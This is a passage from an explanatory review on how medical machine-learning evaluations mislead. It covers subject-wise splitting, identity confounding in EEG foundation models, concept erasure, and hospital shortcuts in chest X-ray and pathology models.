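with *p* = 0.8, *n* = 10 and *z* = 1.96. It runs from 49% to 94%, so the data are compatible with a model that does no better than a coin toss. If each patient supplied 100 images and someone entered 800 correct out of 1,000, the same formula would give 77% to 82%. That range is far too narrow, because the formula assumes that the images are independent.

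The *effective sample size* is the number of independent records that would give the same precision:

effective size = (people × records per person) / (1 + (records per person − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's success on one record and its success on another from the same person. If the model gets either all of a person's images right or none, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 images provide only as much information as 10 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 20, and adding more images from the same ten people can't raise that above 20. Testing 100 people with just one image each and getting 80 right would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%.

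Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, ran into this limit with functional MRI from 40 people. Half were healthy. The others had signs of Parkinson's before any clinical diagnosis, mostly a sleep disorder that can precede the disease. Rahman cut the scans into thousands of slices and tried three splits:

- With slices assigned at random, every network scored about 99% or higher.
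- With one random split by person, the networks scored between 58% and 67%.
- With a split by person that Rahman picked from several because it gave the highest test accuracy, the best network, MobileNet, reached 81%.

Both splits by person had four people in the test set. MobileNet's 67.2% looks precise because it counts slices, but a network can only get between zero and four people right. Three out of four would give a Wilson interval of 30% to 95%. Rahman presents the 81% as a best case and calls all the person-level figures indicative, yet concludes that small networks generalise more reliably than large ones. MobileNet's four-point lead over the next-best single network on the random split is very little evidence, because it comes from four people. Repeated splits also favoured MobileNet, but they all drew on the same 40 people.

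The same caution applies to Ugail and colleagues' main result. They split their 56 people ten times, with about 13 in each test set, and reported a mean balanced accuracy of 93.5% with an interval of 89.6% to 96.8%. That interval describes variation between the splits, as they acknowledge, and the splits reused the same people. If a model had instead been tested once on each person and classified 52 of the 56 correctly, the Wilson interval would be 83% to 97%.

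### Little's objection

Max Little, who refereed Saeb and colleagues' paper, agreed that models can recognise people but disputed the remedy of splitting the data by person. Little assumes that each record arises by picking one of the people in the study at random and then drawing a measurement from that person's own range. Under this assumption, every record is an independent draw from the same overall mixture. A random split by record therefore gives training and test sets with the same distribution, which ordinary cross-validation requires. A split by person doesn't, because the training and test records come from different people's ranges.

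Little found this mismatch in a set of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's, where one feature had a different distribution in each left-out person than in everyone else. Successive recordings from the same person were also almost uncorrelated, so Little saw no sign of the dependence between records that Saeb and colleagues had assumed. On this view, a split by person can overstate the error because it removes part of the pattern the model needs, causing it to underfit. The low score then looks like proof that the record-wise score was inflated.

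But Little's account assumes that the next record will come from someone already in the study, whereas a diagnostic tool is used on new patients. Saeb's group replied that in a small study, a record-wise split would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's from nose length, because nose length helps to identify people.

Recordings from the same person can be correlated across a population even when that person's successive recordings show near-zero correlation. In *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, Yuval and Rosset (2025) use a standard model in which each measurement is the sum of a predictable part, an offset specific to the person, and fresh noise. Within one person, the noise is independent from one measurement to the next, as Little observed. Across a population, the shared offset still makes two measurements from the same person resemble each other.

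Yuval and Rosset also give a condition that covers both positions. Cross-validation estimates the error correctly, on average, if the held-out cases are related to the training data in the same way as future cases will be. If future records come from the same people, a random split can meet the condition. If they come from new people, it fails wherever people have offsets that a model can learn. For squared error, the amount missing from the estimate is

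true error − cross-validation error = 2 × (*C*<sub>held-out</sub> − *C*<sub>future</sub>)

where *C* is the covariance between the model's predictions and the right answers, that is, how far the two rise and fall together. A shared person raises the covariance for held-out records but not for strangers, so the cross-validation error is too low. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, had introduced the correction for squared error, and the later paper extends it to other measures and to neural networks. To use it, a researcher must estimate how records from the same person are related. Splitting by person needs no such estimate.

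*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) tested Little's account by simulation. The researchers gave each of 20 imaginary people a personal average and drew independent records around it. They labelled 13 people as patients, but the disease had no effect on the data. With a record-wise split, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.89. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses between people, 47% of the shuffled runs did at least as well, so the 0.89 came entirely from recognising people. For diagnosis, this is strong evidence against the record-wise split, because the split fails even under the assumptions Little chose to defend it.

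Two parts of the objection still hold. First, a split by person estimates how well the method works when trained on the people available. Training on 30 very different people may give much worse results than training on 3,000, so a low score doesn't prove that the signal is absent. Second, separating people does not remove confounding. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can detect age and score well on people who were not in its training data. Little worried that readers would trust such a result because it followed the recommended procedure. A related problem is that the depression dataset contains only depressed and healthy people, so no way of splitting it can show whether a classifier would mistake anxiety or insomnia for depression.

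Little advised finding the confounder and fixing it. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) offers a test of whether a model's predictions depend on a confounder that the researcher names, such as age. In brain-connectivity data from 1,865 people, the test revealed unreported confounders and cases where the usual corrections may have failed. Removing a confounder can also leak information into the features, and *Confound-leakage* warns that this may have happened when researchers used speech to detect ADHD. After they removed the influence of age, sex, education and depression from the features, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

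### When the same person belongs on both sides

Splitting each person's data between the training and test sets is right when the finished tool will already have data from its user. Del Pup and colleagues make this exception for brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands and are often calibrated to their owner before use. In their third task, 106 people moved or imagined moving the left or right fist. Recognising the person did not reveal the answer, as with the seizure recordings, and splitting by person lowered the scores much less than in the disease tasks.

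Randomly splitting windows between training and test sets is still a poor way to test a calibrated device. Yuval and Rosset describe data in which each measurement has one offset for the person and another for the day. A random split puts windows from the same person and the same day on both sides. In use, the device will record the same person on a new day, so the developer should hold out whole days, preferably the latest ones. A random split is also a poor test of forecasting a patient's illness from earlier measurements. Varoquaux recommends holding out the future measurements, and Saeb's group add that a random split would let the model learn from the patient's later condition to "predict" an earlier one.

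### Ranking patients and tracking one patient

Even when the data are correctly split by person, a model can score well without detecting changes in any one person's pain. In a hypothetical test, two new patients each report ten times whether they are in pain. Anna reports pain nine times and Ben once. A model gives Anna a score of 0.8 every time and Ben 0.3 every time. Its AUC over the 20 reports is 0.90, because most of the pain reports are Anna's and most of the pain-free ones are Ben's. But each patient's score never changes, so a nurse could not use it to find out whether Anna's painkiller had worked.

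To test for this, a researcher can hold the patient fixed. Ding, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, did so with photoplethysmography, the light-based pulse signal that hospital monitors record. They had 52,082 pain assessments from 21,514 patients in critical and emergency care, and no patient appeared in both training and test data. They paired each report of pain with the nearest report of no pain from the same patient during the same stay, within one hour or, in a second analysis, four. The model earns 1 for a pair if it gives the painful moment the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The *within-patient concordance* is

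*C* = average over patients of (average credit over that patient's pairs)

so a patient with twenty pairs counts no more than a patient with one. Anna and Ben's model would get 0.5, the value for guessing.

The main model used the current minute of pulse signal and, where available, a recording from the previous four hours. Ding and colleagues also trained two reduced versions. One used the current recording and information about whether an earlier one existed and how old it was, but not the earlier signal itself. The other used only the current recording. The table gives the results for models trained in critical care and tested in emergency care. Average precision summarises how well a model picks out reports of pain across all test patients. A model that gave everyone the same score would get 0.635.

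| Information given to the model | Average precision, all test patients | Within-patient concordance, four hours (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Current and earlier pulse recordings | 0.824 | 0.718 (0.646–0.786) |
| Current recording, plus existence and age of an earlier one | 0.726 | 0.534 (0.460–0.608) |
| Current recording only | 0.721 | 0.586 (0.514–0.657) |

The middle row resembles the imaginary example. That model was clearly better than a constant score at finding pain reports among new patients in a different care setting. But it was barely better than chance at choosing the painful report from two by the same patient. Adding the earlier recording raised both measures, probably because the model could compare the patient's current pulse with it.

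The main model's concordance was similar whether the pain came first (0.731) or second (0.704), so the score was not simply rising or falling with time. However, the evidence comes from few people, because only patients whose reports changed could form a pair. Of the 2,421 emergency patients, 145 had a pair at four hours and 77 at one hour. In critical care, only 15 patients had a pair within an hour, and the interval for the main model trained there ran from 0.55 to 0.92. Ding and colleagues also describe these results as post hoc, because they had inspected the test sets before making the final choice of model. They also could not match the two moments in a pair for treatment, so a drug given between the reports could change the pulse directly, and the model might be detecting that effect rather than pain.

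## What can still mislead when every test patient is new?

A subject-exclusive split prevents identity confounding, but a model can still score well on new people by detecting something other than the disease. Suppose most of the patients in a study take a drug that alters the EEG and none of the healthy volunteers do. A model that detects the drug will do well on new people from that study but miss patients who have not started treatment.

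Lin and colleagues call this problem the Identity Trap. A model can score well on new people by detecting a real marker of the disease, stable personal traits that happen to match the diagnosis in that group, or both, and its accuracy could be the same in every case. In their June 2026 audit, they therefore used five diagnostic tests to examine the representations inside three EEG foundation models.

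### The stress score of 0.90

The audit examined a result from *From Theory to Application* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adapted LaBraM to detect stress in 18 graduate students in Taiwan. The students filled in a questionnaire about stress, anxiety and depression before each session, then sat in a classroom for a five-minute recording. After the researchers discarded unusually long recordings, 82 remained, 19 of which counted as elevated stress.

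Wang and colleagues divided the data by recording rather than by student. Four random splits gave balanced accuracies of 90%, 87%, 87% and 67%, and the published figure is the highest, 90%. Each test set had only two recordings with elevated stress, which they cut into several hundred overlapping windows. They acknowledged that leaving one case out at a time would be more rigorous, but they lacked the computing power.

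In the version of the data that Lin and colleagues used, 14 of 17 students had the same label in every recording, so a model could usually get the label right by recognising the student. On new students, the three foundation models scored 0.43 to 0.50, and five simpler methods scored 0.48 to 0.55.

The split may not explain the whole difference, because the audit also used 70 recordings instead of 82, kept each model's standard training settings, and reported averages over repeated runs. A fairer comparison, between the average of the four original scores (0.83) and LaBraM's score after full retraining (0.43), still leaves a gap of 40 points.

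The original study also found that LaBraM averaged 81% with pretraining and 54% without it. Wang and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies information the model needs to learn about stress from a small dataset. But with the data split by recording, pretraining could have helped just as much by making the students easier to tell apart.

### Four datasets and three models

Lin and colleagues chose four datasets. Two include recordings of each person in both states, while in the other two almost every person has the same label in all their recordings. Within each pair, one condition has an EEG marker that earlier research has established across people, and the other doesn't.

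| | Established EEG marker | No established marker |
|---|---|---|
| Each person recorded in both states | Mental arithmetic or rest: 36 people, 72 recordings | Sleep-deprived or rested: 36 people, 72 recordings |
| Label belongs to the person | Alzheimer's disease or healthy: 65 people, 65 recordings | Elevated or normal stress: 17 people, 70 recordings |

Mental arithmetic changes the theta rhythm (4 to 8 cycles per second) at the front of the head and the alpha rhythm (8 to 13) towards the back. In Alzheimer's disease, the alpha rhythm at the back tends to be slower and weaker. For stress, researchers have proposed a left-right imbalance in frontal alpha, but the evidence is contested.

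The three models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, all learned by filling in hidden stretches of EEG. LaBraM trained on 2,500 hours of recordings, CBraMod on about 9,000 and REVE on about 60,000. LaBraM's and CBraMod's representations each have 200 numbers, and REVE's has 512.

### How much of the representation is identity?

The first diagnostic, variance decomposition, measures how far the average representation of each person lies from the overall average, and then does the same for each label:

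share of variance = Σ *n*<sub>c</sub> ‖mean<sub>c</sub> − overall mean‖² / Σ ‖*x* − overall mean‖²

The top sum runs over groups (people or labels), with *n*<sub>c</sub> windows in group *c*. The bottom sum runs over all windows *x*.

If a representation is a single number, person A might score 10 at rest and 11 on a task, and person B 20 and 21. The overall mean is 15.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 101. The two people average 10.5 and 20.5, each 5 away from the overall mean, so identity accounts for 4 × 25 = 100 of the 101, or 99%. Rest averages 15 and task 16, each 0.5 away, so the rest-or-task label accounts for 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 1%.

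No single cut-off separates these four scores into rest and task. But if we subtract each person's mean, the scores become −0.5 and +0.5 for both A and B, and any cut-off near zero separates rest from task perfectly. A label can therefore be easy to recover even when it accounts for only 1% of the variance.

In the real representations, identity accounted for 18% to 59% of the variance and the label for 0.5% to 7%. Some of that imbalance is automatic, because there are more people than labels. If the representation were random noise, identity would on average account for (*S* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the variance, where *S* is the number of people and *N* is the total number of windows. Lin and colleagues found that identity's real share was 13 to 89 times this baseline.

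Those multiples are a poor guide to which dataset has the worst problem. The stress data had the lowest identity shares, 18% to 21%, but multiples of 63 to 71. Mental arithmetic had shares of 27% to 30% and multiples of only 13 to 15. The students in the stress data contributed about 316 windows each, compared with 47 per person for arithmetic, and more windows make the baseline smaller and the multiple larger.

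Random noise is also an easy baseline to beat, because neighbouring stretches of anyone's EEG resemble each other even before a model processes them. A comparison with the raw signal is more informative. *DEFT* (2026) reports that a **linear probe**, a simple classifier trained on a frozen representation, identified people more easily from CBraMod's output than from raw EEG features, but predicted the task label only modestly better. *Self-supervised EEG pretraining amplifies individual differences in neural representations* describes a similar effect in another model, NeuroGPT, using recordings from 18 people.

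The pattern does not hold for every kind of brain recording. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) tested foundation models for functional MRI on 955 people and found that their representations broadly failed to distinguish individuals. The models had also lost differences between people that relate to cognition, so this failure was not an advantage.

### Erasing identity

The second diagnostic removes identity and checks what happens to the label. **Concept erasure** means altering a representation so that a linear classifier can no longer read a chosen property from it. Lin and colleagues used a method called LEACE, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on any convex measure of error, if and only if every group has the same mean. To erase identity, then, LEACE makes every person's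 mean equal while changing the representation as little as possible. The formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the overall mean. *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the directions in which people's means differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from *x*.

If A and B each have a second number that is 0 at rest and 1 on the task, their means differ only in the first number. LEACE then replaces the first number with 15 plus the second, so both people become (15, 0) at rest and (16, 1) on the task. Once we have this formula, we can apply it to a record without knowing whose it is, which we can't do when subtracting each person's mean. With only one number, LEACE can't keep rest and task distinct, because the only direction available is the one it has to remove. In general, *k* people take up *k* −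 1 directions, and the representation must have more than that.

Before erasure, a linear probe identified the person with a balanced accuracy between 59% and 99.5%, and afterwards it did no better than chance. For mental arithmetic, accuracy on the label rose by 12 points for LaBraM, 6 for CBraMod and 7 for REVE. For sleep deprivation, where the models started near chance, it rose by 2, 1 and 7 points respectively.

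Lin and colleagues say that erasure closed the gap with a classifier that used hand-made measurements of the EEG rhythms, which scored 84.7% on arithmetic. LaBraM overtook it with 87.5%, but the reported gains put REVE at about 83% and CBraMod at about 77%, still below it. Lin and colleagues also did not apply erasure to the hand-made measurements, so it is unclear how much that classifier would have gained.

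Three more datasets with established markers showed gains of 4 to 27 points. In two datasets without an established marker, the changes ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 5. Including the arithmetic dataset, all 12 combinations of model and marker dataset improved, for which the paper reports *p* = 0.0002. But the three models were tested on the same people, so their results are not independent. If we count each dataset only once, the probability of all four improving by chance is 1 in 16.

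### Do people change in the same direction?

Another of the diagnostics helps to explain why erasure worked for arithmetic. For each person *s*, it takes the average representation in one state minus the average in the other, *Δ*<sub>s</sub>, and compares these differences across every pair of people:

*c* = average over pairs of (*Δ*<sub>i</sub> · *Δ*<sub>j</sub>) / (‖*Δ*<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*Δ*<sub>j</sub>‖)

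*c* is the average cosine of the angle between two people's changes. In the one-number example, both people go up by 1 on the task, so *c* is 1. If B had gone down instead, *c* would be −1, and subtracting the means would not have produced a rule that works for both.

For mental arithmetic, *c* was between 0.07 and 0.15, which is weak agreement (an angle of more than 80 degrees) but higher than the average of about zero expected for unrelated directions. For sleep deprivation, *c* was about zero, so a device calibrated to one person might detect that person's tiredness but be useless for anyone else.

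Removing identity from the data doesn't create this agreement between people. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, 2026) studied people who imagined moving different parts of the body. They recentred each person's data on a common point, which reduced the accuracy of identifying the person from 0.96 to 0.05, the level expected from guessing among 19 people. They also measured which imagined movements looked similar or different within each person's data. Agreement between people on this pattern was 0.18 both before and after recentring.

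As Notaro and colleagues point out, the figure could not have changed, because recentring preserves the distances they used. A second measure could have changed but barely did (0.234 to 0.236).

### Why erasure deletes a fixed diagnosis

Now suppose that A is healthy and B has dementia, and that A still scores 10 and 11 and B still scores 20 and 21. Subtracting each person's mean leaves −0.5 and +0.5 for both, which removes the difference between the healthy person and the sick one.

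Adding more people doesn't solve this problem. The average of all patients' windows is a weighted average of the patients' own means, and the same is true for healthy people. If erasure moves every person's mean to the same point, both group averages are also at that point, and by the theorem above no linear classifier can find the diagnosis. This happens whether the original difference came from the disease or from something irrelevant, so the test can't distinguish between the two. Lin and colleagues accordingly don't report a change in label accuracy for Alzheimer's or stress.

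He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a more general version using two yes-or-no properties. One of their examples is chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and the property to erase is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Suppose we have altered the representation so that tubes make no difference to the mean within either diagnosis group. Call the mean with pneumothorax *m*₁ and the mean without it *m*₀. Then

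mean with tube − mean without tube = (*p*<sub>tube</sub> − *p*<sub>no tube</sub>) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

where *p* is the share of each group that has pneumothorax. To hide the tube across all images, the left side must be zero. Pneumothorax is more common among people with tubes, so the first bracket isn't zero and the second must be. But then the linear signal for pneumothorax has gone as well. Anyone who hides the tube across all images but keeps some of that signal must therefore leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The alternative is to remove the tube's effect only within each diagnosis group, as He and colleagues do with a modified version of LEACE. This can keep the signal, but the diagnosis still gives a clue to whether there is a tube.

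The same trade-off applies to erasing age or sex in a study where patients and healthy volunteers differ in either. Identity is the extreme case because it fully predicts the diagnosis.

A large identity share is therefore not in itself a fault. A chronic disease is a stable difference between people, so a representation that kept no such differences could not detect it. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) takes this view and evaluates a model on whether it preserves each person's stable features while arranging people by disease.

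### Does erasure need data from the test patients?

The gains of 6 to 12 points for arithmetic probably depended on data from the people in the test set. Lin and colleagues don't say so outright, but they removed *k* − 1 directions, where *k* is the number of people in the whole dataset. This implies that they used the test people's identities to calculate those directions.

The probe results support the same conclusion. After erasure, the probe's accuracy on the arithmetic data was 0.0% for all three models, while guessing among 36 people would give 2.8%. Accuracy can fall this far below chance if the eraser was fitted on data that included the probe's test windows. The eraser makes each person's windows average to the common mean. If the windows used to train the probe lie slightly to one side of that mean, the person's remaining windows must lie on the other, so the location the probe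 learned for that person is wrong for the test windows.

This kind of erasure requires knowing which person each recording came from, but not whether that person was resting or doing arithmetic. It still changes the task, because once a person's mean equals the common mean, their average rest window and average arithmetic window lie on opposite sides of it. The classifier then only has to tell which is which, and that requires both recordings. The gain therefore doesn't predict how well a model would do on a new patient who has been recorded only once.

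He and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe fitted to that same data must perform at chance, so its failure is not evidence about new data. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. A linear probe could not distinguish two people whose windows have the same mean but a different spread, but a more flexible probe could. After erasure, a small neural network still identified the person from REVE's representation with 56% accuracy on the sleep data and 40% on the stress data. Its accuracy never exceeded 7% for LaBraM and CBraMod.

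Some papers state more openly what data a new person must provide. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) tested brain-computer interfaces in which each person's first 24 trials, without labels, were used to centre the rest. The paper's own design, which gives each person a separate encoder, uses 48 labelled trials to adapt to someone new. Collecting labelled trials may be acceptable for a device that people will use every day, but it makes no sense for a diagnosis, because the label is what the clinic wants to find out.

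### What carries identity, and where it appears

EEG power falls as frequency rises, roughly in proportion to 1/*f*<sup>χ</sup>. The steepness χ varies between people and is fairly stable within each of them. Rhythms such as alpha appear as peaks on top of this background:

log₁₀ power(*f*) = *b* − χ log₁₀ *f* + peaks

where *b* sets the overall level. For the third diagnostic, Lin and colleagues fitted the background for each recording, divided it out, rebuilt the signal and ran it through the models again.

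This reduced the accuracy of identifying people by 9 to 19 percentage points for LaBraM and CBraMod, but most of the identity information remained. On the arithmetic data, LaBraM's accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, still far above the 2.8% expected from guessing. REVE's accuracy hardly changed. Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aperiodic and low frequency spectral bias in reconstruction based EEG foundation models*, found that models trained to reconstruct EEG are biased towards this background and low frequencies, and encode identity more strongly than the task.

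As a control, Lin and colleagues removed the peaks and kept the background, which changed identification by less than one point. They conclude that the rebuilding process did not cause the earlier drop. However, flattening the background alters the signal much more than removing a few peaks does, so unfamiliar input may still explain part of the drop. Label accuracy did not fall consistently, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

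The fourth diagnostic runs probes at eight depths within each model. Identity was easy to detect within the first two or three processing blocks. For Alzheimer's diagnosis, balanced accuracy peaked in the early layers at 0.78 to 0.83, then declined somewhat. A developer might therefore get better results from an early layer than from the final output.

For stress, accuracy fell from 0.47–0.49 in the early layers to 0.36–0.42 in the final ones. Lin and colleagues describe this as a modest signal that the later layers lose. But guessing gives 0.50, so the early layers show no sign of a signal either.

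### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means retraining the whole model on the labelled recordings, where the frozen approach trains only a small classifier on top. This table gives the change in balanced accuracy on new people, in percentage points, calculated from the scores in the audit:

| Dataset | LaBraM | CBraMod | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | −3.7 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Alzheimer's | −4.5 | +2.1 | +3.4 |
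| Sleep deprivation | +0.4 | −6.1 | −1.4 |
| Stress | −3.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Lin and colleagues write that 10 of the 12 results lie within one point of the frozen model, but by their own scores only three do. Their broader conclusion that fine-tuning rarely helps still holds, because accuracy fell in nine cases. Many of the changes are no larger than the variation between training runs.

Fine-tuning increased identity's share of the variance in all 12 cases, by 10 to 63 points. The largest increase was for CBraMod on the stress data, from 18% to 81%. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the datasets with an established marker, and changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points in the others. Lin and colleagues had predicted this pattern before training. They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whatever is already prominent in a representation, so it can amplify a label only if the representation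 already encodes it to some extent.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper states that the two ranges do not overlap, but they overlap between 0.6 and 0.8. It also reports *p* = 0.002 from 12 results, which come from only four datasets. With two datasets in each group, chance alone would separate the groups perfectly one time in six.

Part of the rise in identity could also be an artefact. Five-fold cross-validation produces five fine-tuned networks, and each person is a test case for only one of them. For the 1/*f* tests on fine-tuned models, the researchers pooled the test windows from all five. If they did the same here, any difference between the networks would count as a difference between people.

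### Traits carry over to new people, but identities don't

A second audit, *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026), helps clarify what an identity probe can show about a subject-exclusive score. It examined privacy in LaBraM and two other models, BIOT and EEGPT. The study separates *identity linkage*, matching a recording to a known person, from *attribute leakage*, reading some property of the recording from its representation. The attributes were features of the power spectrum, the amount of activity at each frequency.

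Linkage is possible only if the person is already in a reference set. Among 20 known people, matching each window to the nearest person's average was right 95% of the time for BIOT, 76% for LaBraM and 47% for EEGPT. For someone outside the set there is no right answer to give. Attributes are different, because a decoder trained on some people can work on others. Tai measured this as

leakage = correlation(true attributes, decoded attributes) − best correlation from a control

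where the controls were random or shuffled representations. With BIOT, the leakage was 0.75 when training and test windows came from the same people, and 0.40 when a decoder trained on 13 people was tested on the other 7. It stayed above zero on new people in all eight settings, although the intervals come from only five random splits of small groups.

A score on new people can still mislead if attributes that carry over to them happen to correlate with the diagnosis. The identity probe in the first audit measures linkage, since it is tested on other windows from people it has already seen, so its accuracy of up to 99.5% doesn't show that a score on new people is misleading. Hiding identity doesn't remove the attributes. When Tai added noise to the representations, linkage fell but the attributes could still be read from them.

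Some of these attributes are clinically relevant. For example, the slowing of alpha in Alzheimer's disease is a feature of the power spectrum. The study didn't test any diagnoses, so it can't show which attributes a clinical classifier would use.

Tai also found that a decoder built for one model worked on each of the other models' representations of new people, after a simple linear conversion. The models evidently pick up some of the same attributes. If several of them agree on a diagnosis, they may all be relying on the same trait, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

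### The Alzheimer's score remains ambiguous

The frozen models scored 0.75 to 0.81 on new people in the Alzheimer's dataset. Distinguishing a real disease marker from personal traits matters more here than in the other three datasets, but the five diagnostics can't do it. Erasing identity also erases the diagnosis, and there is no change within a person to compare across people. Each person also has only one recording, so "identity" includes how the electrodes were positioned that day.

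Lin and colleagues say that pretraining gave an advantage on this dataset over both the hand-made measurements and ordinary neural networks. The advantage over the hand-made measurements is clear, since they scored 0.59. But four networks without pretraining scored 0.77 to 0.79, better than two of the three frozen models.

In the audit, removing the rhythmic peaks, which include alpha, changed the accuracy for Alzheimer's by no more than half a point. The authors give this result little weight, but accuracy should have fallen further if the models had depended on the established marker. They may have used something else. The procedure may also have left enough of the alpha rhythm behind, or the newly trained classifier may have switched to another cue that worked just as well. Lin and colleagues conclude that for a fixed diagnosis, researchers have to check the model's features against independent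 physiological evidence.

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tries to rule out other explanations for a good score. Two controls compare the pretrained model with stronger hand-made measurements and with the same network given random weights. Two others are training on shuffled labels and adapting the model to a related task with scrambled labels. No task met all four of the study's conditions for crediting the model with transferable knowledge of disease. One task was distinguishing Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, using the same public data as the audit.

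The study also used 1,187 Korean recordings from people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. Five foundation models had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.68, while simple hand-designed measurements reached 0.73. In a separate comparison, REVE did better with random weights (0.67) than with its pretrained weights (0.57). The data had no general patient identifiers, so some patients may have been in both the training and test sets. On 172 recordings marked as having no patient overlap, the simple measurements still had a higher AUC than REVE (0.72 versus 0.57).

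All five models perfectly distinguished the Korean recordings from a Western dataset, with an AUC of 1.00. Zare does not attribute this to any one of hospital, equipment or population, because the two datasets differ in all three.

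## Do image and movement models learn the hospital instead of the disease?

A model's ability to tell Korean EEGs from Western ones is harmless by itself, but it becomes a problem when the recording site also predicts the diagnosis. It often does, because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are.

Suppose a cancer centre and a screening clinic use different scanners and each contribute 1,000 patients to a dataset. At the cancer centre 800 patients have cancer, and at the clinic 200 do. A model that detects only the scanner, and scores every image from the cancer centre higher, classifies 1,600 of the 2,000 patients correctly and has an AUC of 0.80. A subject-exclusive split doesn't lower either figure, because each hospital's test patients are scanned on the same machine as its training patients. Within each hospital the AUC is 0.5, and at a third hospital with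 the same type of scanner as the cancer centre, the model would classify every patient as having cancer.

### Chest X-rays and their files

John Zech and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). They trained and tested networks to screen for pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai and Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. Networks could also identify the hospital system and department an X-ray came from with extremely high accuracy.

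The direction of the beam is another possible cue, since staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed, from front to back. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a classifier to ignore the direction, and that classifier did better than a standard one on another hospital's data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, concluded that models detecting COVID-19 from X-rays relied on shortcuts rather than signs of the disease.

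Some cues lie outside the picture. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. They trained a classifier only on properties of each image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation on the training images, but scored 0.496 on the collection's official test set, which is no better than guessing.

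Evidently someone had stored or processed the normal and pneumonia images differently in the training set, and that difference did not carry over to the test set. The released data don't include enough information to establish how this happened. Some published studies have pooled all the images and split them again at random, which puts the same file differences in both the training and test sets. One of these studies reported 98.8% accuracy. The network with the highest AUC in Vangala and colleagues' tests had an accuracy of 85.8% on the official test set, though the two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

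Vangala and colleagues caution that their result doesn't prove that any particular neural network uses the file differences. A network receives pixels, not file sizes, although compression and resizing can leave traces in the pixels. Their network had an AUC of 0.974 on the official test set, where file properties no longer predicted the label, so the network must have learned something else as well. But it also flagged 37% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia. The training and test sets differ most in their normal images. A classifier could tell which set a normal image came from with an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.664 for pneumonia images.

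### How tissue slides reveal their hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of tissue, usually coloured with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of non-biological variation. A pathology foundation model works on small patches of a scanned slide, and its representations can encode how the slide was prepared and scanned as well as features of the tissue.

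Public data can make the problem worse. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public slide collections, has specimens from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the code can infer the cancer type from it.

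To measure how strongly the medical centre shapes a representation, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the **robustness index**. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations. They then added up two counts over all patches:

2025 index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

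A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes these neighbourhoods more than the centre does. The later benchmark PathoROB, from Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, uses the same name for a different formula:

PathoROB index = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* is the number of neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and *OS* is the number with another class from the same centre. The formula ignores neighbours that match on both or on neither. As an example, take a tumour patch from hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours:

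| Neighbour | Number | Same class? | Same centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | yes | yes |
| Tumour, another hospital (*SO*) | 1 | yes | no |
| Normal, hospital A (*OS*) | 3 | no | yes |
| Normal, another hospital | 1 | no | no |

Six neighbours share the class and eight share the hospital, so the 2025 index is 6/8, or 0.75. The PathoROB index is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. For the same neighbours, the 2025 index is above 1 exactly when the PathoROB index is above 0.5, because both require *SO* to be larger than *OS*. But the five neighbours that share both the class and the hospital pull the 2025 index towards 1 and have no effect on the PathoROB index. PathoROB also uses different datasets and numbers of neighbours, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

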